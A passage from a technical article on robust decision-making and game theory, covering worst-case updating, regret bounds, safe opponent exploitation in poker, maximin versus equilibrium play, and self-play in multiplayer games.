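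$$\min_{(m,b)}\big[m(f)+b\big],$$

where $m(f)$ is the total of $f$ weighted by $m$. When the agent makes an observation, it does the following for each pair:

1. It removes from $m$ everything that the observation has ruled out.
2. It adds to $b$ the points that its plan would have earned, according to $m$, in the cases it has just removed.
3. It rescales all the values in the same way, which doesn't affect which action is best.

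An ordinary Bayesian discards the cases in the second step. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every action, and the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

Here is the red light again. Let $a$ be the probability of red with Heads and $c$ the probability of red with Tails. The planner knows only that $a$ is at most 2/3 and $c$ at most 1/3. Its plan was to guess Heads on green, which would have earned $\frac23-a$, so this is the offset. If it now guesses Heads with probability $q$, its value before rescaling is

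$$aq+c(1-q)+\left(\tfrac23-a\right).$$

The worst case is $a=\frac23$ and $c=0$, where the value is $\frac23q$. This is highest at $q=1$, so the planner guesses Heads as planned. The offset links the two colours by counting the points the planner would have earned on green. If seeing red makes Heads less likely under some distribution, seeing green must make it more likely.

The method can preserve a bad plan as well as a good one. Suppose the planner had intended to guess at random on green. The offset is then $\frac12(1-a-c)$, and the same calculation makes random guessing the best response to red, with a value of 1/2. To get 2/3, the planner has to choose its whole plan well at the start. It also has to remember what it would have done in situations that never arose, and its update depends on its payoffs, unlike an update by Bayes' rule.

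Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working reinforcement-learning agent of this kind. In an environment with probabilities that the agents couldn't know, it had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do. The implementation covers only problems in which the state never changes, so it doesn't show whether the approach would work for long plans.

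### Learning while nature resists

An agent that does not initially know which hypothesis is true has to learn as it acts. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves how quickly it can do so. In each round the agent chooses an action, sees an outcome and receives a reward. A model $M$ assigns to each action a convex set of possible outcome distributions. Nature can pick any distribution from the set, including the most damaging one, based on everything that has happened so far.

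Let $V_M$ be the best worst-case reward per round for an agent that knows $M$. If $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$T\,V_M-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

taken for the most damaging behaviour that $M$ allows. The agent therefore competes with the security level of the true model. Trying to match the best policy in hindsight would be hopeless in some of these problems, because the unavoidable regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

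The algorithm estimates how nature will respond using a kind of prediction market. Each model is a bettor, and a model that keeps making better predictions than the market gains wealth and influence. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the market's reward prediction is too high. This bettor is needed because a true model may give only a lower bound on an action's reward, such as 0.7. If the actual reward is 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction is consistent with the model but still too high. The agent then chooses actions that either keep regret low or help distinguish between the models.

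Appel and Kosoy apply the method to two cases. The first is robust linear bandits, in which each model corresponds to a point in a $Z$-dimensional space and constrains the outcomes through linear equations. Their regret bound grows as $Z\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the geometry of the problem. The bound in Kosoy's earlier work grew as $Z^2\sqrt{T}$.

The second case is a robust Markov decision process that the agent plays in $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Apart from logarithms and constants, regret grows as

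$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

The best earlier bound grew as $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$, and one factor of $H$ came from a different reward scale. Without that factor, the new bound is smaller once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. With 10 states and 5 actions, that is 50 million episodes. At that point, if each episode has 10 steps, both bounds allow an average shortfall of about 0.1 per episode, on a scale where an episode is worth roughly 1.

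These results depend on several assumptions:

- At least one model in the agent's class must be true, meaning that nature always stays within the sets it gives. This is much weaker than requiring an exact description of the world, but an agent whose models all leave out something important gets no guarantee.
- In the second case, the numbers of states and actions are finite, and the agent sees the state. Each model must also allow some behaviour of nature under which the expected remaining reward never exceeds 1.
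- Regret is an average over chance, so single episodes can go much worse.
- The agent has unlimited computing power. The algorithm isn't efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ in the second case. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) takes up the question of computation for bandits.

If several of the agent's models are true, its average reward approaches or exceeds the highest of their security levels, whether or not nature is hostile. In the long run, the agent benefits from any regularity in nature's behaviour that one of its models describes, even if it has no model of the rest of that behaviour.

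## An opponent whose behaviour cannot be predicted

A robust planner treats nature as hostile, although nature has no stake in the result. An opponent in a zero-sum game does have a stake, but it may play badly, and the planner usually can't predict how it will play. In a two-player zero-sum game, the planner doesn't need to, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees it at least the value of the game against every opponent.

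An equilibrium strategy can miss the chance to exploit a predictable opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The equilibrium strategy is to play each move at random a third of the time, which averages 0 points per round against any opponent. It averages 0 even against an opponent who always plays rock, whereas always playing paper would win a point every round.

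Equilibrium strategies profit from some mistakes. In poker, an opponent who folds the best possible hand loses money to an equilibrium strategy, because folding it is never a best response. But in rock-paper-scissors, all three moves are best responses to the equilibrium strategy, so no sequence of moves lowers the opponent's expected score.

### Profit and safety

To beat an opponent who keeps playing rock, a player has to stop playing the equilibrium strategy and risk losing. Always playing paper is the best response, but it loses a point every round if the opponent switches to scissors. The opponent may even have played rock as bait.

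*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent follows a model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays freely, knowing the player's strategy. According to *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), the player computes the response by solving a larger game that starts with a chance move only the opponent sees. With probability $p$, this move leads to a copy of the game in which the opponent follows the model. Otherwise it leads to an ordinary copy.

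In effect, the player chooses the strategy $\sigma$ that maximises

$$p\,g(\sigma)-(1-p)\,e(\sigma),$$

where $g(\sigma)$ is its average gain over the value of the game if the model is right, and $e(\sigma)$ is its exploitability. If the model is "always rock", the solution is the equilibrium strategy for $p$ below 1/3 and always paper for $p$ above 2/3. In between, the player chooses paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third:

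| Strategy | Average against always rock | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted Nash response, $p=1/2$ | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Always paper in two-thirds of rounds, equilibrium in the rest | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Always paper | 1 | −1 |

The simple mixture in the third row wins as much from the rock player as the restricted response does, but it risks twice as much. It still plays scissors, which loses to rock, one time in nine, and it plays too little rock to deter an opponent from switching to scissors.

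For a given $p$, no strategy with the same exploitability wins more against the model than the restricted response. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) describes $p$ as the player's confidence in its model. The equilibrium strategy scores at least 0 under the formula, so the restricted response must too, and its exploitability is therefore at most $p/(1-p)$ times its gain against the model. At $p=1/2$ the player never risks more than it expects to win against the model, but at $p=0.9$ it may risk up to nine times that amount.

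In practice the risk can be far smaller. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested an approximate version in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game used in research. With $p=1/2$, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain, but it sometimes exceeded the gain against opponents who played close to optimally.

### Risking only the opponent's gifts

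A restricted response gives up part of the security guarantee in every round. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies how a player can keep the whole guarantee over a match by risking only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth option, conceding the round. If it concedes once, the player is 1 point above what equilibrium play guarantees. The player can then safely play paper for a round, because losing to scissors would only bring the total back to the guaranteed 0. If the opponent plays rock, the player wins another point and can now risk 2.

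Only the opponent's mistakes add to the player's allowance. A lucky win with a random move adds nothing, because choosing at random averaged 0 against the opponent's move. In poker, the player often doesn't see the cards the opponent folded, so it can't tell whether the fold was a mistake. To stay safe, it has to assume the fold was correct.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this rule never lets the player exploit the rock player, because playing rock isn't a mistake against the equilibrium strategy and the allowance stays at 0. To profit, the player would have to risk more than the opponent has given it.

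Programs for larger games start from an approximate equilibrium strategy because they don't have an exact one. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, therefore measure safety from the worst-case payoff of that strategy instead of the value of the game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) also argues that the usual safety standard is too strict for programs whose ordinary play is already exploitable.

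### Checking each strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, set a fixed limit on risk and check every strategy against it. Their program works like this in Leduc hold'em:

1. It starts with a near-equilibrium strategy and sorts the opponent's actions into 12 groups, by betting round, strength of hand and whether the opponent faces a raise.
2. It computes a confidence interval for how often the opponent takes each action in each group. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole interval is more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency.
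3. It builds a model of the opponent that departs from equilibrium by the smallest amount the intervals allow.
4. It computes restricted responses to this model for several values of $p$, using a version that applies $p$ separately at each information set.
5. Before playing a new strategy, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it. It rejects any strategy with an exploitability above 0.15 chips per hand.

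The guarantee comes entirely from the last step. The program's average payoff in every hand is at least the value of the game minus 0.15, apart from a small error in computing that value. This holds even if the opponent knows the strategy and adapts to it. If the program's model of the opponent is wrong, its profit may fall, but the bound still holds.

Li and Huang tested the program on 24 opponents, with ten runs of 800 hands against each. The gains below are averages over the last fifth of the hands, in chips per hand:

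| Method | Gain over equilibrium play | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Certified restricted response | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Full best response only after a proven profit | 0.034 | not certified |

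The certified method kept 92% of the simple mixture's gain with about 7% of its exploitability. The mixture was much more exploitable because a best response to a nearly optimal opponent is often an extreme strategy. Small weaknesses in the model determine how it plays everywhere, which another opponent can exploit.

The fixed restricted response also stayed within the budget without any check, so much of the safety comes from the kind of response rather than the certificate. The certificate matters when $p$ is too high. In a separate test on six opponents, fixing $p$ at 0.7 produced an exploitability of 0.248. Li and Huang also tried an opponent that played badly at first and then switched to a best response. It won 0.009 chips per hand from the certified program and 1.25 from a version with no budget.

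The program missed most of the available profit because mistakes take a long time to confirm. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time when equilibrium play calls for 10%, confirming the difference takes about a thousand observations, and 800 hands supply only 40 to 155 per group. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders that a best response could exploit for at least 1.3 chips per hand, but the program gained nothing because the situations where they blundered came up too rarely. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) likewise describes the success of opponent modelling in such games as quite limited so far.

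The budget of 0.15 chips per hand also allows the program to lose an average of 120 chips over 800 hands to an opponent who has made no mistakes, which Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule would not allow.

The method is limited to small games because it needs an exact check. The check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, but nobody can do it for full no-limit hold'em. Li and Huang leave larger games to future work. Extending the method to them would need a reliable upper bound on exploitability, and training an adversary, as researchers did against KataGo, gives only a lower bound.

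### Learning from results

A player can also adapt without building a model of the opponent. Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, gives each action a weight and chooses it with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is what that action would have earned and $\eta$ is a step size, so actions that would have earned more become more likely to be chosen.

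With $N$ actions, $T$ rounds, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable step size, Hedge's average regret per round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}.$$

Regret here means external regret, the shortfall from the best single action in hindsight. With 3 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 74 points in total, or 0.0074 per round. It holds however the opponent chooses its moves.

If a loss in rock-paper-scissors is worth 0, a tie 1/2 and a win 1, the value of the game is 1/2. After 300 rounds against an opponent who always plays rock, Hedge chooses paper about 99% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds it averages 0.996 points per round, for a total about 37 points lower than always playing paper would earn.

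Hedge also keeps most of the security guarantee. The best single action against any sequence of opponent moves averages at least the value of the game. Hedge therefore averages at least 0.493 over 10,000 rounds, even against an opponent who knows the algorithm.

This doesn't remove the trade-off between profit and safety, because Hedge can still fall 74 points short of the security level over those rounds. In a match of 100 rounds, the bound rises to 0.074 per round. Using Hedge also requires knowing what every action would have earned. For a player that sees only its own payoff, *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives a bound for a related algorithm, EXP3. With 3 actions and 10,000 rounds, that bound is about 0.048 per round.

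### Opponents who react

External regret compares the player's result with what another action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. But the opponent might have moved differently if the player had. The bound for Hedge still holds in that case, but it no longer measures how much the player could have earned.

Policy regret takes the opponent's reactions into account. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the payoff in round $t$ when the player's actions up to then are $a_1,\dots,a_t$, and let $A_1,\dots,A_T$ be the actions it really chose. The two kinds of regret over $T$ rounds are

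$$\text{external: }\ \max_a\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(A_1,\dots,A_{t-1},a)-u_t(A_1,\dots,A_t)\big],$$

$$\text{policy: }\ \max_a\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a,\dots,a)-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(A_1,\dots,A_t).$$

Arora and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Any algorithm chooses some action in the first round with probability $q>0$. An opponent can make every later payoff 0 if the player opens with that action, and 1 otherwise. The algorithm then loses about $q$ points per round on average compared with repeating a different action. With three actions, the opponent can always find one with $q$ of at least 1/3. External regret is zero throughout, because in each round all actions would have earned the same.

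The argument also works in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the opponent plays at random forever if the player opens with rock, and otherwise plays rock forever. Always playing paper would earn 1 in every round after the first. A player that opens at random chooses rock a third of the time. After that opening, it averages 1/2 however it plays. This is still its security level, but it lost the chance to earn more before it could learn that its first move mattered.

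*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that the two aims can conflict. Against some opponents, keeping either kind of regret low makes the other grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose the opponent plays scissors in the round after the player plays paper, and rock in the round after the player plays rock or scissors. Always playing rock ties every round after the first, while always playing paper or always playing scissors loses them. Always playing rock therefore gives almost no policy regret, but its external regret is 1/2 per round because paper would have beaten each of the opponent's rocks.

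A player who alternates paper and rock beats this opponent every time, which is much better than either measure indicates. Policy regret as defined above does not account for this because it compares the player only with strategies that repeat a single action.

If the opponent remembers only the last $m$ rounds, the player can achieve low policy regret. Arora and colleagues have the player repeat each action for a batch of rounds and then learn from the average payoff. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the opponent behaves as if the player had always chosen that action. With EXP3, total policy regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for external regret. For 3 actions and an opponent that remembers one round, their bound on policy regret is about 0.25 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.05 after a million.

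### Learning in longer games

Machine-learning researchers call stochastic games Markov games, and usually study them as a series of episodes with a fixed number of steps. Suppose an opponent keeps the same secret code of 30 left-or-right choices in every episode. The player gets a point at the end of an episode only if its own 30 choices match the code, and it gets no earlier sign of whether it is on track. The best fixed plan wins every episode, but there are about a billion possible codes, so the player needs more than 500 million episodes on average to find the right one.

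In 2021 Yi Tian and colleagues proved that when the player of a Markov game can't see the opponent's actions, the number of episodes needed to match the best plan in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They also gave an algorithm that approaches the value of the game much faster.

Computation can be an obstacle even when the opponent never changes its strategy. Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu showed in 2020 that an efficient way to find best responses in Markov games would also solve a problem about learning parities from noisy data, for which no efficient method is known.

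### Predicting an opponent who also predicts

A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using. It updates these probabilities after every round and plays a best response to its prediction. If the prior gives the opponent's true strategy zero probability, the player may never learn to predict the opponent.

For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player assumes that its opponent draws moves from fixed but unknown frequencies, so it counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to the totals. An opponent who knows this can work out the player's next move and beat it. The opponent's moves then cycle through scissors, paper and rock, in that order, and each stays close to a third of the total. The player's estimated frequencies are right, but it loses every round and scores far below the average of 1/2 it could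 have secured without learning.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions under which Bayesian players learn to predict each other. The players repeat the same game forever, see each other's actions and know their own payoffs. Each plays a best response to its beliefs and gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the other's actual strategy. Play then eventually gets arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In rock-paper-scissors, each player therefore ends up averaging about 1/2, which it could have guaranteed from the start.

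It is difficult to find a set of strategies for the priors to cover, because the opponent's strategy is a best response to a prior that must itself include the player's strategy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Its set contains strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Best responses to priors over this set are also in it. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, best responses fall outside it.

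John Nachbar proved that richer sets run into a contradiction. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list four properties that no set of strategies can have together in games like rock-paper-scissors:

- Each player learns to predict any opponent whose strategy is in the set.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming its moves, give another strategy in the set.
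- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that uses only moves the first makes with more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Suppose a player uses a deterministic strategy from the set. Renaming each of its moves as the move that beats it gives a second strategy, which is also in the set. If the opponent uses this second strategy, the player loses every round. But the player should learn to predict the opponent, because the opponent's strategy is in the set, and a player who can predict the next move should win.

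Leike and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a set that lacks the third property. Their strategies are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how such programs will behave. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below $p$, and may answer at random if it is exactly $p$. Suppose a program asks which of 0 and 1 it is itself more likely to output, then outputs the other. The oracle answers at random, so the program outputs each number half the time and there is no contradiction. The set of all such programs includes every computable strategy and best responses to a wide range of priors over the set.

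Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another objection in 2001. A rational player has a reason to randomise only if two actions are worth exactly the same, and small random changes to the payoffs almost always break such ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set excludes such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs to make the ties exact. This removes the contradiction with their theorem, but it doesn't help players whose payoffs vary in the way Foster and Young describe.

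A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example with Matching Pennies, in which player 1 wins if the two choices match and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 repeats Heads, Heads, Tails, while player 2 always plays Heads and wins a third of the time. Player 2 could win every round if it learned the pattern. But neither player experiments, because under its prior any departure from its current strategy will very likely lead to zero reward forever.

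Thompson sampling solves this problem by making players explore. A player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this over their set of hypotheses, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1, even in an unknown game. Wyeth and colleagues later fully proved the result for ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game. They say the 2016 paper had suggested this but not proved it.

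These theorems describe the long run and don't specify how many rounds it takes. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. An algorithm's answers can eventually settle on the right ones, but a user can't tell when that has happened. All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. If the opponent's strategy lies outside the set, the theorems don't guarantee the player even the value of the game.

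## More than two players, or interests that are not opposed

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least their security level. With more than two players, or when one player's gain need not be the other's loss, it can guarantee less. Such games can also have several equilibria, and strategies taken from different ones may not form an equilibrium when played together.

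### An equilibrium strategy that secures too little

Suppose two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Each cell gives Row's payoff first, then Column's:

| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Row chooses Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

According to *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2002), the economist Robert Aumann presented this game in 1985. In every cell, one of the players would rather switch, so an equilibrium has to involve randomising. If Row chooses Top half the time, Column averages 3 with either option, and if Column chooses Left half the time, Row also averages 3 with either option. These strategies form the only equilibrium.

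Row's half-and-half strategy averages 4 against Left but only 2 against Right, so it secures 2. Choosing Top with probability 3/4 averages 3 against both, so Row's security level is 3. That equals Row's equilibrium payoff, even though its equilibrium strategy guarantees only 2. The same is true of Column, which can secure 3 by choosing Left with probability 1/4.

The shortfall arises because Row's equilibrium probabilities depend only on Column's payoffs: they are the ones that make Column indifferent between Left and Right. If Column's payoff of 6 were 10, Row would choose Top only a third of the time in equilibrium, even though its own payoffs were unchanged, and would then secure just 4/3. In a zero-sum game, Column's payoffs are Row's with the sign reversed, so making Column indifferent also guarantees Row the same expected payoff whether Column chooses Left or Right.

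Column can also hurt Row without lowering its own expected payoff. Against the half-and-half strategy, Column averages 3 with either Left or Right, while Row averages 4 or 2 depending on which Column chooses. Row's expected 3 depends on Column mixing in exactly the right proportions, which Column has no reason to prefer to any others.

### Which strategy should Row play?

Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed the merits of maximin play in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972). The abstract describes examples, from zero-sum games with several moves, against the usual view that players should follow minimax strategies. But according to *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026), Aumann and Maschler also leaned towards maximin in games like this one, where the equilibrium gives a player no more than the security level. John Harsanyi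 called such games "unprofitable" and defended maximin as the rational choice. Aumann wrote in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985) that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies."

Row's maximin strategy gives it an average of 3 whatever Column does, and Row can find it with a linear program knowing only its own payoffs. Row can expect the same average from its equilibrium strategy only if Column also plays its equilibrium strategy.

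The argument for equilibrium is that if both players are advised to play maximin and know it, each can gain by ignoring the advice. If Row plays maximin, choosing Top three-quarters of the time, Column can average 4.5 by always choosing Left. If Column plays maximin, choosing Left a quarter of the time, Row can average 3.5 by always choosing Top. Only when the advice is an equilibrium can both players know it and have nothing to gain by departing from it.

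This is a good argument about what the players can consistently believe, but it gives Row little reason to mix half and half. If Column follows its equilibrium strategy, every strategy Row could play, including maximin, earns 3 on average. By playing maximin, Row gives up only the extra it would earn if Column chose Left more than half the time. If both players try to exploit each other's maximin play, they end up at Top and Left, where Row gets 2.

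### When maximin matches the equilibrium payoff

Row's maximin and equilibrium payoffs are both 3 because the two must be equal in this game. Row's maximin mix gives Row the same average whatever Column does, and Column's equilibrium mix gives Row the same average whatever Row does. When Row plays the first mix and Column plays the second, Row's average must equal both of these, so they are the same number. Tennenholtz proves this for games with two options each, provided that no option dominates another, Row's maximin strategy randomises, and a player's two options never give that player exactly the same payoff against a given choice by the other. *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* (Pruzhansky, 2013) describes a similar result for larger games in which the equilibrium uses every option.

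If the maximin strategy doesn't randomise, a player's equilibrium payoff can be higher than the payoff maximin guarantees. In Tennenholtz's counterexample, Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Row's payoffs against Left and Right are 100 and 40 for Top, and 60 and 50 for Bottom. Column's corresponding payoffs are 100 and 210 when Row chooses Top, and 200 and 90 when Row chooses Bottom. The only equilibrium gives Row an average of 52. Row can guarantee 50 by always choosing Bottom, while its equilibrium strategy guarantees only 45, so Row would risk 5 points to gain 2 by playing the equilibrium strategy.

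The payoff a player can guarantee can also be close to its equilibrium payoff when there are many players. When many users choose between two communication lines that slow down with traffic, each can guarantee about 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff, whatever the others do.

Defenders of equilibrium often point out that it pays every player at least its security level. Hargreaves Heap and Seven reply that a maximin player may get more than its security level too, so the comparison should be between actual payoffs. Here is a symmetric game that illustrates their point, with one player's payoffs in the cells:

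| | Other cooperates | Other undercuts | Other sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Undercut | 4 | 1 | −10 |
| Sabotage | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Sabotage is always worse than cooperating for the player who uses it, so a rational player never does. Once sabotage is ruled out, undercutting is better than cooperating whatever the other player does, and the only equilibrium gives each player 1. A maximin player, however, has to guard against sabotage, so it cooperates, which guarantees it at least 0. When two maximin players meet, each gets 3.

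The 3 isn't guaranteed, since a maximin player in this game gets 0 against an equilibrium player, who gets 4. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give examples in which the maximin player does at least as well as the equilibrium player when the two meet. They also prove that games where mutual maximin beats every equilibrium exist whenever one player has at least two options and the other at least three, and that these games keep this property under small changes to the payoffs.

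Players who can make binding agreements can often do better still. In the game with Row and Column, if Column always chooses Left and Row keeps a promise to choose Top exactly 60% of the time, both average 3.6. But Row would earn 6 by breaking the promise and always choosing Bottom. *Further thoughts on the minimax principle* (Eilon, 1973) concludes that players need restraint and cooperation to beat the maximin result in such games.

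### Choosing between equilibria

A player who decides on equilibrium play still has to choose which equilibrium to play. This equilibrium selection problem arises even when the players want the same thing. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example in which two players get 1 each if they make the same choice between A and B, and 0 otherwise. If one has learned to play A and the other B, each is following an equilibrium strategy, but both get 0. Either player could have secured an average of 1/2 by choosing between A and B with equal probability.

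In a two-player zero-sum game, this can't happen, because any equilibrium strategy of one player works with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Adding a third player brings the problem back, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, use a majority vote as an example. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If they all agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the player in the minority loses 1, and the other two gain 1/2 each:

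| | Both others choose 0 | The others disagree | Both others choose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player chooses 0 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Player chooses 1 | −1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1, because in either case a player who switched alone would lose 1. But neither choice is safe, because a player who chooses one number while the other two players choose the other loses 1.

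The most the player can guarantee itself is an average of −1/2, by choosing at random. If all three players choose at random, that is a third equilibrium and each averages 0, but if both opponents then switch to 1, the player's average falls to −1/2. If the opponents can secretly share a coin flip, as members of a hidden team might, they can hold the player to an average of −1/2 even if it knows their plan but not the result of the flip.

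### Conditions for an equal share

The game treats all three players alike, so a natural goal is an equal share of the total payoff, which here is 0. In a two-player symmetric zero-sum game, a player can always secure this. Ge and colleagues show that with more players, two conditions make it possible to come close over many rounds:

- All opponents use the same strategy.
- The opponents can't change that strategy arbitrarily fast, and the player learns from what they do.

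The majority vote shows why opponents must not adapt too fast. If both opponents know the player's probabilities and in every round pick the number the player is less likely to choose, the player loses at least 1/2 per round on average.

Reversing the payoffs, so that the minority player wins 1 and each of the others loses 1/2, shows why the opponents must use the same strategy. If one opponent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the player is in the majority whatever it does, so it loses 1/2 every round even if it knows both opponents' strategies.

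When both conditions hold, the player could average 0, an equal share, by copying the strategy that all the opponents use, because the game is symmetric and everyone would be playing the same way. The best single action against that strategy must do at least as well. Hedge's regret per round shrinks towards zero, so against opponents who never change, it comes close to an equal share or better.

Against opponents who change slowly, the player can simply repeat whatever one of them did in the previous round. Let $V$ be the total amount by which the player's expected payoffs change over a match of $T$ rounds, adding up the largest change from each round to the next. Copying then averages at least

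$$-\frac{V+1}{T}.$$

With $V=100$ and 10,000 rounds, this is about −0.01 per round. A more elaborate algorithm tracks the best action as it changes. Its shortfall grows as $(V/T)^{1/3}$, or about 0.22 here before constants and logarithms, but that shortfall is relative to the best possible action in each round, so the algorithm can win more than the copying strategy if the opponents play badly enough.

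These conditions are less restrictive than they look. Suppose a gaming site has a pool of $N$ players and fills each $n$-player table at random. Facing $n-1$ strangers is almost the same as facing $n-1$ copies of the pool's average strategy. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the expected payoffs differ by at most $2(n-2)^2/N$, or 0.0032 for a six-player table and a pool of 10,000. One player is also unlikely to have much effect on how the pool plays.

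Ge and colleagues tested whether self-play would find an equal share in the majority vote when both opponents choose 1 with probability 51%. Against them, always choosing 1 averages about 0.01 and always choosing 0 about −0.01. Hedge learned to choose 1 in all 100 runs. Self-play from scratch settled on 0 in 52% of runs, because it never played against the actual opponents. Starting self-play from a copy of the opponents' strategy only reduced this to 48%.

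In a second game, with 30 players, every version of self-play learned a strategy that averaged −12.67, while Hedge's strategy averaged 1. That game was designed to mislead self-play, so it is little evidence of how often such failures occur. Hedge's strategies weren't secure either, since a player who always chooses 1 in the majority vote loses 1 per round if both opponents switch to 0.

### Games that nearly split into two-player contests

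Self-play has nevertheless worked well in some games with several players, including poker. MacQueen and Wright give a possible explanation. Suppose each player has a separate contest with every other player, must use the same strategy in all of them, and receives the total payoff. If the two players' payoffs in each contest always add up to a constant, players can keep some of the protection they would have in a two-player zero-sum game.

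Their result bounds how far a strategy's average against new opponents can fall below its average in training. For a broad class of self-play methods and $n$ players, the fall is at most

$$(n-1)\gamma+2\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the most by which any player's payoff differs from its payoff in a nearby game that splits exactly into contests, and $\gamma$ is the most that anyone could gain in a single contest by changing strategy when the players are in or near an equilibrium of the whole nearby game. Because each contest has a constant total, each of the at most $n-1$ opponents can lower the player's payoff by at most $\gamma$ by changing strategy. The $2\delta$ allows for the error in both payoffs being compared.

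A game can split perfectly into games between pairs of players and still leave a player exposed to losses. In one three-player example, A can relax or defend, while B and C can each attack A or attack each other. An attack on A takes 1 point from A if A relaxes and nothing if A defends. If B attacks C while C attacks A, B takes 1 point from C, and likewise with B and C reversed. Otherwise, no points pass between B and C.

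In one equilibrium, A relaxes while B and C attack each other, and everyone gets 0. If B alone attacked A instead, it would take 1 from A and lose 1 to C, for no net gain. But if B and C both attack A, A loses 2, and B and C gain 1 each. A could have secured 0 by defending. In this game $\delta=0$ and $\gamma=1$, so the bound is exactly 2.

Three-player Leduc hold'em seems to be much safer. MacQueen and Wright trained strategies with CFR+ from many random starting points, then looked for a game made up of separate two-player contests that closely matched Leduc in the parts of the game those strategies reached. On average they found $\delta=0.009$ and $\gamma=0.004$, which would make the bound 0.026. The largest losses they measured were on average 2.5 times smaller than the bounds. However, these bounds cover only opponents trained in the same way, since the match might be poor elsewhere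 in the game. In a toy version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where self-play tends to produce conventions that strangers don't share, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ were much higher.

### Re-solving with several players

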